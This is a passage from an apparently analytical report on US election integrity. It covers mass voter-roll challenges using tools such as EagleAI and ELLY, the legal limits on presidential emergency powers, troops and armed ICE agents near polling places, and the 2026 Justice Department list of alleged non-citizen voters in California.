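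That comes to about 360 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented in 2012 and about 220 in 2014. The researchers' overall estimate was roughly 300. Legitimate votes are at risk partly because the older registration is not always the abandoned one. Someone who moves away and later returns may start using their original registration again, and some states update the registration date whenever a voter changes any detail.

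These were Iowa's matches with a limited group of states, and double voting may be more common elsewhere. If it were ten times as common, the policy would still put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote it stopped. Some of the legitimate voters would find out in time and register again, especially in states that allow registration on election day.

### True the Vote and the change-of-address lists

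In December 2020, shortly before two Georgia runoffs that would decide control of the US Senate, a Texas group called True the Vote announced challenges to the eligibility of more than 364,000 Georgia voters. It had compared the voter roll with the Postal Service's change-of-address records. Those records don't include dates of birth, and many people who forward their mail, such as students and soldiers, can still lawfully vote at their old address.

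Fair Fight, a voting rights group, and several voters sued True the Vote, its founder Catherine Engelbrecht and some of the Georgians involved in the challenges. They argued that the campaign violated the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters. After a trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia ruled for True the Vote in *Fair Fight Inc. v. True the Vote* (2024), although the judge harshly criticized the quality of its list. By that reasoning, a careless list is not by itself intimidation. But a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, who might decide differently if a group published voters' names or sent people to their homes.

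### Voters wrongly flagged as having moved

Even official systems with much better data make mistakes about who has moved. The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit run by its member states, compares voter rolls with change-of-address data, driving licence records and other states' rolls. In October 2017 it gave Wisconsin a list of 341,855 voters who might have moved. When the state sent each of them a postcard, 6,153 confirmed that they were still at the same address. Wisconsin took the other 335,702 off the roll.

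Some of those people then turned up to vote in a February 2018 primary. Wisconsin restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data, and for the next three elections it gave polling places a separate book listing the remaining suspected movers. Anyone listed who still lived at their registered address could sign the book and vote.

Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, used these books to measure the mistakes. They matched books from a random sample of precincts, covering 60,145 people, with the statewide voter file to see who had voted and from which address. They estimated that at least 4 per cent of the people in the books had voted from the address ERIC's data marked as out of date. This is a minimum because it leaves out people who had not moved but did not vote. Among those in the books who voted in 2018, the figure was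 about 9 per cent.

The errors were more common among minority voters. About 6.5 per cent of minority voters in the books voted from the flagged address, compared with about 2.7 per cent of white voters, and Black voters had the highest rate. The gap shrank by about a third when the researchers compared people within the same municipality. Flats and crowded households did not explain the gap, although the researchers had expected them to because those addresses are harder to match. The researchers suspect that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which address is the latest. They did not suggest that anyone had targeted these voters.

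Huber and colleagues still think states should use ERIC, because most of the people it flagged had moved. Their findings are a stronger argument against private challenges, because private challengers have much less information and would send their lists to election boards that may have only days to check them.

### EagleAI, ELLY and how much AI they use

In 2023 activists began using EagleAI, a program developed by Rick Richards, a retired doctor from Augusta, Georgia. It combines voter rolls with public sources such as property tax records, changes of address and obituaries. It also uses zoning codes and Google Street View, according to WABE's *State Election Board member wants to give Georgians' personal data to EagleAI*. Demos, in *Understanding Flawed Data Methodologies Underlying Mass Voter Challenges*, reports that some of EagleAI's voter data seems to have been out of date, and that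 True the Vote promotes a similar tool called IV3.

The name EagleAI suggests artificial intelligence, and 404 Media's *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls* describes the program that way. Its developer pronounces the name "Eagle Eye" and has given conflicting answers about whether it uses AI, according to the Brennan Center. He and journalists describe a program that collects records, flags differences between them and fills in forms, all of which ordinary database software could do. At a demonstration in March 2023, the program could complete a challenge form, attach supporting material and hold the filing until ten days before the election board's next meeting, according to Democracy Docket's *The Right's Dangerous and Unreliable Alternative to ERIC*.

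In 2024 an activist used EagleAI to challenge just under 800 voters in Bibb County, Georgia. They included 159 Mercer University students with the same campus address, 48 people registered at P.O. boxes or UPS centres, and 585 people who he claimed had registered in two places. One board member told him that "anybody can make a spreadsheet," according to The Current's *New software is designed to challenge voter rolls* (2024). The board rejected the challenges, explaining that students on a campus share an address, that homeless people and people escaping abuse may need a P.O. box, and that most of the people whose addresses had changed hadn't tried to vote in years, according to OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024).

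Richards now promotes a successor called ELLY, which draws on more than 20 sources but, like EagleAI, lacks full birth dates, Social Security numbers and driving licence numbers. Anne Dover, the elections director in Cherokee County, Georgia, tested it against official records in 2026. ELLY had flagged her spouse as possibly voting twice and a board member's living wife as possibly dead. Dover also checked 50 voters it had listed at non-residential addresses and found those addresses wrong too. According to Groves, Richards accepts that the tool produces false positives but says it only points out discrepancies for election officials to investigate.

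His argument would be stronger if the tool's users treated its results that way. In June 2026 an investigator for Georgia's State Election Board sent Chatham County about 220 registrations that ELLY had identified, with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL". ProPublica's *Members of Georgia's Election Board Have Been Coordinating With Cleta Mitchell's Network* reports that board members and staff had been working with the Election Integrity Network, an activist group led by Mitchell, a lawyer who helped Trump contest the 2020 result. Janice Johnston, a former board member named in the article, said she supported election integrity "wherever it comes from".

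A county can easily dismiss a citizen's spreadsheet, but ignoring Georgia's State Election Board is riskier because the board can seek to replace county boards for poor performance. It has had this power since 2021, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia State Election Board tests limits ahead of midterms* (2026). The Georgia Supreme Court overrode several of the board's rules in 2025.

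### How often challenges succeed

County boards have rejected most challenges. The figures below come from different sets of Georgia counties, some of which overlap, so adding them would not give a state total.

| Period | Counties | Voters challenged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to mid-2023 | 30 | About 100,000 | At least 2,350 removed and 8,700 put in "challenged" or similar status | ProPublica |
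| July to October 2024 | 45 | More than 63,000 | Barely 1 per cent removed or put in "challenged" status | Associated Press |
| July to September 2024 | Four in metro Atlanta | More than 45,000 | Fewer than 50 removed | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

The share of challenges that succeeded fell from about 11 per cent to about 1 per cent, probably because boards became used to the lists and stopped accepting them. Six activists filed about 89,000 of the challenges in the first row.

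Nobody appears to have published a total for voter challenges in 2026. The Brennan Center warned in July that mass challenges were likely before the midterms, according to Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections*. The best-documented case came after the vote and involved only four voters. Max Clavijo, a member of Forsyth County's election board and of the Election Integrity Network, used ELLY data to question their ballots because they were supposedly dead. ProPublica's *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* found all four alive, and the board rejected the challenge.

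ELLY's supporters planned wider uses for its data. In September, a commentator on a podcast with Richards said the data could "set up challenges to those who lose". In October, Richards promised activists and Republican candidates data from more than 3,000 counties. Like the federal lists of suspected non-citizens, this data could help a losing candidate contest a count even if no election board would remove a voter because of it.

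### The case that the rolls are badly kept

Challengers are right that voter rolls contain many outdated registrations. About a tenth of Americans move each year, many without telling election officials, and by one estimate up to one registration in eight is no longer valid. *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025) describes how some groups treat removals as disenfranchisement while others call the rolls "dirty". Richards complains that county boards "just denied" the challenges without seriously considering them.

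*How ELLY Is Revolutionizing Voter Roll Maintenance Across America* (Bruch, 2026) presents the supporters' evidence. State Election Board investigators used ELLY to identify nearly 100,000 people who had left Georgia and registered elsewhere but were still on its roll, 40,427 of whom had voted in their new state. They also reported nearly 43,000 dead people and over 2,500 non-citizens on the roll, and more registered voters than adult citizens in almost half of Georgia's counties.

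These figures come from the tool that Dover found unreliable, and nobody independent seems to have checked them. None of the sources that Bruch lists for ELLY records citizenship, so it is unclear how the investigators could have identified non-citizens. Even if the other figures are right, they mostly describe outdated registrations. Someone who moves from Georgia to Florida and votes there has done nothing wrong unless they also vote in Georgia. In Iowa's data, double voting occurred in seven of nearly 26,000 known duplicate registrations. Counties can also have more registrations than adult citizens because federal law makes states wait before removing someone who seems to have moved.

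Outdated registrations still cost money, because election offices send mail to people who have moved away, and they make false claims of fraud easier to believe. The best-supported remedy is for more states to share driving licence data and Social Security digits through a system like ERIC. The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* made a similar case years ago, criticising New York and California for belonging to neither ERIC nor Crosscheck. Private challengers can't get those identifiers, for good privacy reasons, so their lists will always be worse than the ones states could make.

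Activists have had little success using the courts to force states to act. In May 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that two Georgians could not sue the secretary of state over discrepancies they had found on the voter roll. The court held that a loss of confidence in elections was not a specific enough injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Election Skeptics Lose Bid to Revive Voter Roll Suit* (2026). This leaves county challenges as the activists' main legal tool.

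### Whether AI would overwhelm the boards

Filing challenges already takes very little effort. Schneider went from challenging 13 names to nearly 15,800 in seven months in 2022, so AI can't make it much easier. AI could do much more to change how the challenges look. Boards have often dismissed whole lists because the challenger could not explain the data. Like a state trying to get around the 90-day period, a challenger could use AI to write a separate file for each voter, with a photograph of the building and one of Georgia's accepted grounds. The evidence might be no better, but a board could no longer reject thousands of challenges in one vote without seeming careless.

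If officials spent just 15 minutes on each of the 63,000 challenges in the second row of the table, the work would take about 15,750 hours, which is a year of full-time work for nearly eight people. Officials would have had less than three months before the quiet period began. Some boards would hire temporary staff, and others might start approving challenges to clear the backlog.

Election offices could also use software to respond to challenges. They have data that challengers lack, including full birth dates, identification numbers and voting histories, so a program could reject most chance matches in minutes. Dover quickly found ELLY's mistakes. But software can't determine where someone lives now, and few people answered the postcards Wisconsin sent to ask. Using the same tool to prepare challenges and judge them would be a poor solution. EagleAI's backers have proposed that counties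 use it to judge challenges, which would mean checking the program's claims against its own data.

Limiting how many challenges one person can file would help at first. If Georgia had capped challenges at 100 per person, the six most active challengers could have filed at most 600 instead of about 89,000. But a national network could get around a cap by recruiting more volunteers and giving each a list.

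A rule on evidence would be harder to evade. States could require challengers to swear that they personally know the facts about each voter, such as that a house is empty or a neighbour has died. AI can write the statement, but it can't give the signer that knowledge, and a false oath carries a risk of prosecution. People who had only data could still send it to the election office as a tip, which officials could check without a hearing or a deadline. Some true claims would take longer to resolve, but this seems a minor drawback given how rarely outdated registrations lead to illegal votes.

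Earlier deadlines would also help. Georgia's quiet period is 45 days, half the 90 days in the federal NVRA, so for about six weeks a county board can still hear challenges while federal law bars systematic removals. A board that upheld thousands of challenges from a single list during those weeks would arguably break federal law, but a voter might have to sue to prove it.

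## Emergency powers, troops and federal agents at elections

A president commands the armed forces and directs several federal police agencies without needing state officials' support, but no statute lets him use that power to postpone a federal election or take over the running of one. Only Congress can move the date, as the Congressional Research Service concluded in 2020 when COVID-19 raised the question. In *In Case of Emergency*, Bower and Roberts (2026) reviewed the emergency laws that some Trump supporters want him to use and found that no statute gives a president authority over elections.

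The president can still lawfully send troops and agents to many places for other reasons, including some near polling places. A separate set of laws limits what they may do there. The most important dates from 1865, and courts have barely begun to apply it to the federal forces a president has today.

### What declaring an emergency does

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in the Vietnam War era because it feared that presidents were overusing emergency powers. A president who declares an emergency under the Act has to name a specific statute that grants emergency powers, and the declaration gives him only the powers in that statute.

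In 2018, Trump declared an emergency over foreign interference in elections, and Joe Biden extended it every year he was in office, according to Landers (2026), in *Trump says he's not mulling a draft executive order to seize control*. Neither president gained any say over how states vote. The statute behind the declaration, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), covers money and property, letting the president freeze foreign assets and block transactions. Biden's administration used it to sanction Iranian and Russian actors.

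IEEPA would apply to voting machines only if their owners were foreigners with some connection to election interference, and Bower and Roberts say that none of the main vendors fits that description. The government may confiscate property outright only when the United States is in an armed conflict with its owners. The country was at war with Iran when Bower and Roberts were writing, but that wouldn't allow it to confiscate Georgia's ballot scanners, which Iran doesn't own. The Act also excludes mail that transfers nothing of value, which seems to protect postal ballots.

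In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority found no such power in the text, and the other three added that Congress must speak clearly when it hands over a power of great economic or political importance. IEEPA is therefore very unlikely to cover voter registration.

A president could also claim power as commander in chief instead of relying on a statute. Harry Truman did so during the Korean War, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he then has only his own constitutional powers. A president has almost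 no constitutional power over elections, since the Constitution leaves the rules to the states and Congress.

Courts have not settled whether a president must prove that a declared emergency exists. An incumbent might therefore be able to invent one, but he would still need a statute that gave him useful powers in an emergency.

### The draft emergency order

In February 2026 The Washington Post reported that activists who claimed to be coordinating with the White House were circulating a draft order declaring an election emergency. Democracy Docket published a version dated 12 April 2025 in *Read a draft of the emergency executive order for Trump*. Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer who has known Trump since school, told Bower and Roberts that he wrote a "precursor" to it and emailed the April version to the president.

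The 17-page draft would make every voter register again in person with proof of citizenship. It would end most mail voting, ban drop boxes and require each precinct to count its ballots by hand in public. It would also let private citizens search federal databases to challenge other people's eligibility, giving the activists behind the mass challenges the identifiers they now lack.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to restrain presidents. Ticktin argues instead that Congress passed it to give the president the power to take charge during a foreign attack, when no government could work "with no one in charge". Some of the draft's supporters go further and say he needs no other statute. The draft does cite other laws, including one on the security of federal agencies' computers and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence but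 gives him no such power over states.

When PBS News asked Trump about the draft on 27 February, he replied "Who told you that?" and said he wasn't considering an emergency. The Korea Times reported that by the eve of the midterms he was declining to rule one out. Bower and Roberts call the people behind the draft "largely fringe actors" and doubt he would sign it as written. They worry more that he might adopt parts of it. They expect most states to ignore such an order and courts to support those states, but some Republican-run states might use it as an excuse to break their own election laws.

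Enforcing the draft against an unwilling state would be very hard without force. Someone would have to stop counties from using their scanners or counting mail ballots, which would probably mean sending federal agents or soldiers.

### Troops and the Illinois ruling

The Posse Comitatus Act bars the military from enforcing the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. In October 2025 Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration agents and federal property around Chicago, and sent Texas Guard members there too. He relied on a statute that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

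The government argued that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, such as those of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Six U.S. Supreme Court justices decided in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) that the phrase probably means the regular military. Five of them added that if the president must first be unable to enforce the law with the regular military, the statute probably applies only where the military could legally enforce the law, which is rare under the Posse Comitatus Act.

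The government replied that protecting federal staff and buildings doesn't count as executing the laws, so the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply. The majority answered that, in that case, a statute about executing the laws wouldn't cover the mission either. The ruling is preliminary. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Clarence Thomas, had "serious doubts" about it and objected that the Court had relied on an argument Illinois had given up. Trump then announced he was withdrawing the federalised Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but promised to return, perhaps "in a much different and stronger form", according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*.

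The ruling leaves the president two options. He could send regular troops under a claimed constitutional power to protect federal property, or he could invoke the Insurrection Act, which is widely understood to be an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. The majority neither accepted nor rejected the claimed power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that the decision might lead presidents to use the regular military more.

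The Insurrection Act has three main provisions. The first applies only when a state asks for help. The second applies when "the President considers" that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The third covers insurrections, domestic violence, unlawful combinations or conspiracies that deprive people of their rights or obstruct federal law.

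An incumbent could try to call alleged election fraud a conspiracy of that kind, and the wording is broad enough to make the attempt worrying. How closely judges would examine his claim is unsettled, although none of the lower courts that heard the Guard cases accepted that they had no power to review his decision. Even a valid invocation would only let troops enforce existing law, and would not let the president write new election rules or decide which ballots count.

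### The bans on troops and armed agents

A separate criminal law restricts troops at the polls, whatever authority brought them into a city. Section 592 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for anyone in federal civil or military service to order, bring or keep "troops or armed men" at a place where a general or special election is being held. The penalty is up to five years in prison, and a convicted official can never hold federal office again. The only exception is for force needed "to repel armed enemies of the United States". The original 1865 law also allowed troops to keep the peace at the polls, but Congress removed that exception in 1909, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

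| Law | Whom it restrains | What it bars | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posse Comitatus Act | The military | Enforcing the law at home | Yields to an express exception, such as the Insurrection Act |
| Section 592 | Anyone in federal service | Ordering, bringing or keeping troops or armed men at the polls | Does not cover primaries; exception for armed enemies |
| Section 593 | Members of the armed forces | Setting voter qualifications, blocking voters, obstructing election officials | Does not cover civilian agents |
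| Voting Rights Act | Federal officials as well as private citizens | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters or people helping them | A judge has to find that the conduct intimidates |

*Troops at Polls*, Election Judgments' guide to the statute, describes the limit on primaries, and PolicyRisk's *Interference by Armed Forces* gives a fuller account of section 593. ICE and the FBI are civilian agencies, so the Posse Comitatus Act and section 593 don't restrain them. Nearly all the legal limits on armed civilian agents at elections come from section 592 and the Voting Rights Act.

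If a president used the Insurrection Act to put soldiers in polling places, he would probably argue that the Act overrides section 592. That argument seems weak, because section 592 contains no exception for insurrections. Congress also removed keeping order at the polls from the law in 1909 as a reason for sending armed men.

### Serving a warrant near a polling place

On 1 September 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said ICE would go to a polling place only if there was a threat to it or "we're serving a warrant on someone that we have been actively tracking down". The city of Denver and three advocacy groups sued nine days later, as Colorado Politics' *Denver sues Trump to block armed ICE agents from polling sites* (2026) reported. DHS says it plans no operations targeting polling places.

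Section 592 has no exception for warrants, and the Justice Department seems to have interpreted it strictly in the past. According to the guide reprinted by Election Judgments, FBI agents may not investigate inside polling places on election day, because they must carry guns on duty. Much the same reasoning applies to an ICE agent looking for a fugitive. But Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that in 2026 the department ended its long-standing guidance on law enforcement at polling places.

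Mullin's other example, a gunman threatening voters, is harder to dismiss, because few people would want the nearest federal officers to stay away. Congress left protecting voters in such cases to state and local police, whom section 592 does not restrain, and a single criminal is not obviously an "armed enemy of the United States". The law gives up some protection against ordinary violence so that presidents can't use such threats as a pretext for sending troops or armed federal agents to the polls.

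The area the ban covers is less clear. Steve Huefner, a law professor at Ohio State University, told News From The States that such prohibitions usually apply within about 100 feet of a polling site. The Brennan Center thinks section 592 covers anywhere people cast or count votes. Denver's suit asked for a ban near drop boxes and places where officials count or certify ballots, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Suit Challenges Trump Administration Move to Allow Some ICE Presence*. When the Brennan Center examined the question in July 2026, no court had ruled on how the section applies to modern federal agents, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026).

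Another gap in section 592 is that it may not cover primaries. The lawsuit alleges that in May armed ICE agents detained someone in the car park of a San Antonio polling place until the sheriff ordered the agents off the property. MundoNow's *Denver Sues Trump Administration to Block ICE at Polling Stations* (2026) also describes agents entering a polling place in Syracuse, New York, in June to question an election volunteer. The San Antonio detention took place during a primary, and the Syracuse visit probably did too.

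An arrest just outside the protected area can be legal and still frighten voters. On election day in November, ICE made arrests at a shopping plaza less than ten minutes from a polling place in Mesa, Arizona, according to an organiser quoted in KJZZ's *After months of training for possibility of ICE at polling places* (2026). Under most readings of section 592, the agents were far enough away to comply. The organiser said voters still came in huge numbers.

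### Monitors and home visits

Unarmed Justice Department monitors don't fall under section 592, and the department has sent observers to polling places for decades. State law mostly decides where they may stand and whom they may talk to. Colorado, for example, requires observers to have the secretary of state's permission unless a court orders otherwise. The distinction is less clear for some employees who normally carry guns but can leave them behind. For the November 2026 midterms, the department drew monitors from agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to *ICE and FBI agents stay off polling places for US midterms* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *DOJ Faces Limits On Poll Monitors In Midterm Elections* (Karp, 2026) reports that a federal judge allowed some law enforcement staff to serve as monitors but restricted who could serve and what they could do.

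The Voting Rights Act is more useful in cases like these because its ban on voter intimidation applies whether or not officers are armed or near a polling place. In autumn 2026 armed DHS officers visited people's homes to ask whether they had voted illegally as non-citizens. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín found that the visits probably amounted to voter intimidation. She wrote that bad data and highly publicised arrests had created an "objectively reasonable fear" that would discourage citizens from helping others to vote, according to KJZZ's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026).

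Her order covered nine states. It barred officers from targeting people they knew or suspected were citizens, and from acting on the government's data matches without investigating further. DHS said it had no plans to question people it believed were citizens. An official at its immigration service said staff reviewed the records by hand before passing them on, though he acknowledged a "low possibility" that the records would include citizens.

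Some of the data reportedly came from AI. HR NEWS cites a Scripps News report that the judge mentioned "unknown artificial intelligence tools". Court records on SAVE describe no such tools, so the agents' lists may have come from different software. The HR NEWS account doesn't explain what the tools did, but a false match could send armed officers to a citizen's door a few weeks before an election.

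### Seizing machines or ballots after the vote

A president who disliked the early results might want to seize the voting machines, as the draft order Trump considered in December 2020 would have done. Trump said in January 2026 that he regretted not seizing them. IEEPA would not authorize this, and *Youngstown* is an obvious precedent against seizing machines by decree, because Truman also claimed to be protecting national security when he seized the steel mills.

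Section 592 might stop armed agents from collecting the machines, but it covers only places where an election "is held". A government lawyer would argue that the election ended when the polls closed, so the law no longer covered a county warehouse. The Campaign Legal Center, a voting rights group, says the law covers election offices that receive ballots, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration says it has no plans for ICE officers at polls*. This broader reading makes more sense while officials are still counting, since nobody has won until they finish. It is harder to defend for seizures long after the count, such as the FBI's seizure of Fulton County's 2020 ballots.

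An incumbent's most plausible way to seize ballots is an ordinary search warrant. A judge must approve it, but hears only from the government before signing. County officials would then have little choice but to hand over the ballots and go to court to get them back. A seizure during the count could also interrupt it.

Some election offices have prepared for visits by federal agents. Officials in Boulder County, Colorado, trained staff to recognise a valid federal warrant, and other Colorado counties tightened their ballot tracking so they could show exactly what agents had taken. UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections*, which summarises a CNN report, also says poll workers in Wisconsin were advised to check agents' identification and warrants and to keep agents outside where possible.

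Democrats in Congress have tried to limit these powers. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Protect Our Polls Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require Congress to approve any use of the "armed enemies" exception. It would also limit a president's power to use the military or federal agents to seize election material, according to her office's summary, *The Protect our Polls Act* (2026). Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee blocked a separate proposal to deny funds for troops to seize ballots or machines, Lawfare reported.

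### Soldiers in a city for another reason

Suppose a president sends troops to a large city in late October to protect a federal building from protesters, and they are still there on election day. The president says the deployment has nothing to do with the election. Section 592 would not require the troops to leave the city, because a city is too large to be the "place" where an election is held. But they would have to stay away from polling places, and a commander who knowingly posted soldiers outside one could be committing a crime.

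Whether the troops could be in the city would depend on the unsettled questions from the Illinois case. The government made its position harder to defend when it told the Supreme Court that regular troops were so badly suited to protecting immigration agents in Chicago that using them would "significantly impede" enforcement of the law. Just Security calls this a "stunning concession". A president who then sent regular troops to do the same work the week before an election would have to explain the change.

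Voters could also argue that the deployment was intimidation. Their case would be much stronger if the troops patrolled only neighbourhoods that voted for the other party, or arrived without any sign of unrest. If there really had been violence, a judge would be reluctant to order the troops out.

Putting just two soldiers at each of the country's nearly 96,000 voting locations would take more than 190,000 people, compared with the 300 Guard members Trump called up in Illinois. But a few hundred soldiers could cover the main routes to the polls in one or two cities, and in a close state that might be all he needed.

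### Who would enforce the bans

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, and the president can dismiss its leaders. A president who ordered agents to the polls would be unlikely to want the department to charge the officials who obeyed him, and he could pardon them before leaving office. He might also claim immunity, since the Supreme Court has protected presidents from prosecution for some official acts.

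According to the guide reprinted by Election Judgments, section 592 applies to officials who order armed personnel to the polls, not to the people who follow the orders. A cabinet secretary or field office director who gives such an order therefore takes the main legal risk. Without a pardon, they could face charges under the next administration and a lifetime ban from federal office. That risk might lead a cautious official to ask for a written order or refuse.

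State prosecutors don't answer to the president, and he can't pardon state crimes. The State Democracy Research Initiative, at the University of Wisconsin Law School, has examined whether state bans on election interference can constrain federal officials. Federal officials generally have immunity from state charges for acts that federal law authorises. An agent would have a weak claim to immunity for blocking a polling place in breach of a federal ban, but a good claim for making a lawful arrest nearby.

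Defendants could also cite a 1974 law under which the federal election-crime statutes "supersede and preempt" state law on elections to federal office. Read literally, the law would override many of the rules that states use to run federal elections, so a judge would probably read it more narrowly. The argument might still delay a prosecution for months.

Civil courts can act much faster, but their speed varies a lot.

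| Dispute | Start | First ruling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to prosecute officials over disputed ballots | Suit filed 29 October 2026 | Temporary ban, 30 October | One day |
| National Guard in Chicago | Call-up on 4 October 2025 | Deployment blocked, 9 October | Five days |
| DHS home visits | Suit filed in September 2026 | Limits ordered, 21 October | At least three weeks |
| Armed ICE agents at polling places | Denver's suit filed 10 September 2026 | None on the merits by late October | More than six weeks |

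The dates come from IBTimes UK's *Trump Officials Barred From Threatening Election Authorities* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025), KJZZ and HR NEWS. In the fastest case, the plaintiffs had specific letters threatening officials. Judge Trina Thompson ruled before the government had responded, and the Justice Department criticised her for it. She also required the government to disclose any pending search warrant applications or subpoenas to the court. Denver was challenging a policy that consisted mostly of Mullin's remarks, and the administration denied having such a plan.

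Even a court order issued within a day would come too late if agents arrived on the afternoon of an election. David Becker, a former Justice Department lawyer who runs an election research group, told the Associated Press that local governments were ready to go to court as soon as an armed agent appeared. A judge could then order the agents to leave, but could not easily bring back voters who had already gone home. In a presidential election, the exception for catastrophes might let a state extend voting, but a court would have to decide whether a raid qualified.

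### Whether "armed men" could include machines

A president might one day be able to station armed drones at polling places instead of sending people. Operators could control the drones from another state, or the drones could patrol autonomously. Courts have not settled how section 592 applies to armed ICE agents, and whether it covers remote or autonomous weapons is also an open question.

The obvious argument against applying the law to drones is that a drone is not a man, and its operator is not "at" the polling place. Judges also tend to read unclear criminal laws narrowly, because people should be able to tell what might send them to prison. A defence lawyer could argue that Congress had many chances to ban weapons as well as the people carrying them, and did not.

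On the other side, the section is aimed at the official who gives the order, since it covers anyone who "has under his authority or control" the troops or armed men. Its exception uses the words "such force" for what the section bans. Congress evidently wanted to keep federal force away from voters, and an armed drone overhead would intimidate them at least as much as a soldier at the door. On this reading, it would matter little whether the drone was autonomous, because the official who sent it would still be responsible. The law's purpose supports applying it to drones, but the word "men" supports the defence, and a prosecutor could easily lose.

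If soldiers flew the drone, section 593 would be a safer basis for charges. It forbids members of the armed forces to stop qualified voters from voting, whether by "force, threat, intimidation, advice or otherwise", so it would apply whatever equipment they used. It would not cover a drone flown by ICE.

Unarmed machines are more likely to appear before armed ones. Facial recognition cameras could identify people queuing to vote and check them against immigration records. The phrase "armed men" can't be read to cover cameras, so challengers would have to show intimidation under the Voting Rights Act. Martínez-Olguín's ruling would help them because she considered what voters could reasonably fear and the quality of the government's data.

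Congress could settle the question about weapons by adding a few words to section 592. The official title of Slotkin's bill still refers to "troops or armed men".

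## The November 2026 midterms as a test

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House and about a third of the Senate. Trump was not on the ballot, but the vote would decide whether he had a friendly Congress for his last two years. In 2020 the Justice Department's leaders refused to support his claims of fraud. In 2026 the department told states to set aside ballots, sued to block a result in Alaska and announced a record number of polling monitors. It said it was enforcing federal law against illegal voting and fraud.

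### The list of 20,000 Californians

On 13 October the department gave California the names of about 20,000 registered voters it considered likely non-citizens. It wanted the state to check their citizenship before counting their ballots. Voting had already begun, and the state refused. The department sued two days later, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. It also sent lists to all 58 counties, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to force California to separate mail ballots* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged 28 people on the list with registering illegally, and the administration threatened to prosecute officials who processed ballots from voters on it.

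To make the list, the department bought a commercial dataset containing part of California's voter roll and looked for people who also had numbers in the federal immigration system, as Mother Jones explains in *Trump's list of alleged noncitizen voters in California* (2026). Immigrants keep those numbers after they become citizens, so the comparison was bound to include naturalised voters. The department presumably narrowed the results, because California has millions of naturalised citizens. Trent McCotter, the deputy attorney general, said these were the people it was "kind of the most confident" about, but conceded that some might be citizens.

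The government resisted sharing the list, calling a request for it a "fishing expedition". On 30 October a judge ordered the government to give a copy to the groups suing the administration, the Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights (CHIRLA) and a voting rights project at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two of the project's analysts filed their findings the next day. Of the 20,930 names, 8,880 (42 per cent) did not match anyone in the state's current voter file, and at least 22 belonged to US citizens, according to the Associated Press' *Over 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* (2026). The analysts thought nearly 7,500 people on the list were "highly likely" to be naturalised citizens.

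The analysts were working for one side of the lawsuit, and Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor, co-signed the filing. Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor leading the California case, called their analysis "bogus". But several counties had also found errors, and a Justice Department lawyer agreed in court that it was "a fair statement" to say the list had a high error rate, according to KTVU's *Supreme Court rejects Trump administration push*. If all the likely naturalised citizens were among the 12,050 people who matched the voter file, they would make up more than 60 per cent of that group. Some of the remaining 4,500 or so may well be non-citizens who should not have registered.

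Los Angeles County checked a sample of 200 people from the list. ABC News' *‘High percentage’ of DOJ’s California noncitizen voters list born in US* (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent had told officials they were born in the United States and 71.2 per cent had no voting history. *LA County checked a sample of voters on DOJ’s ‘noncitizen’ list* (Rivas, 2026) puts the US-born share at about one in four. Both figures may be right, because the county probably calculated its percentages from only the people whose records it could find (71.2 per cent of 200 would be 142.4 people). If it found about 125 records, 50 US-born voters would be 40 per cent of those records and a quarter of the whole sample. Since US-born voters rarely have immigration numbers, many of these were probably false matches with immigrants who had similar names.

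The government had a reasonable argument for waiting. It asked the Supreme Court to make California keep the disputed ballots separate while the case continued, not discard them (Gooding, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Trump's demand to set aside California ballots*). Its lawyers said they needed local officials' help to verify the names, and that legal votes would count in the end. But by then voters had returned more than six million mail ballots, and officials said finding the disputed ones was logistically impossible. Citizens on the list would also have lost their votes if nobody confirmed their status before the count closed.

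Judge David Carter, a Clinton appointee, rejected the department's request on 28 October, writing that "never before in American history" had the federal government tried to coerce state and local officials in this way on the eve of an election (Sabalow and Olmos, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Trump's California 20,000 ballot case*). A divided appeals panel agreed. On 2 November the Supreme Court turned the department down in one unsigned sentence, with no noted dissent and without asking California to respond. It gave no reasons, so it may have thought that the government had no right to make the demand, or only that the demand came too late. A list sent in the summer of 2028 would avoid the timing problem.

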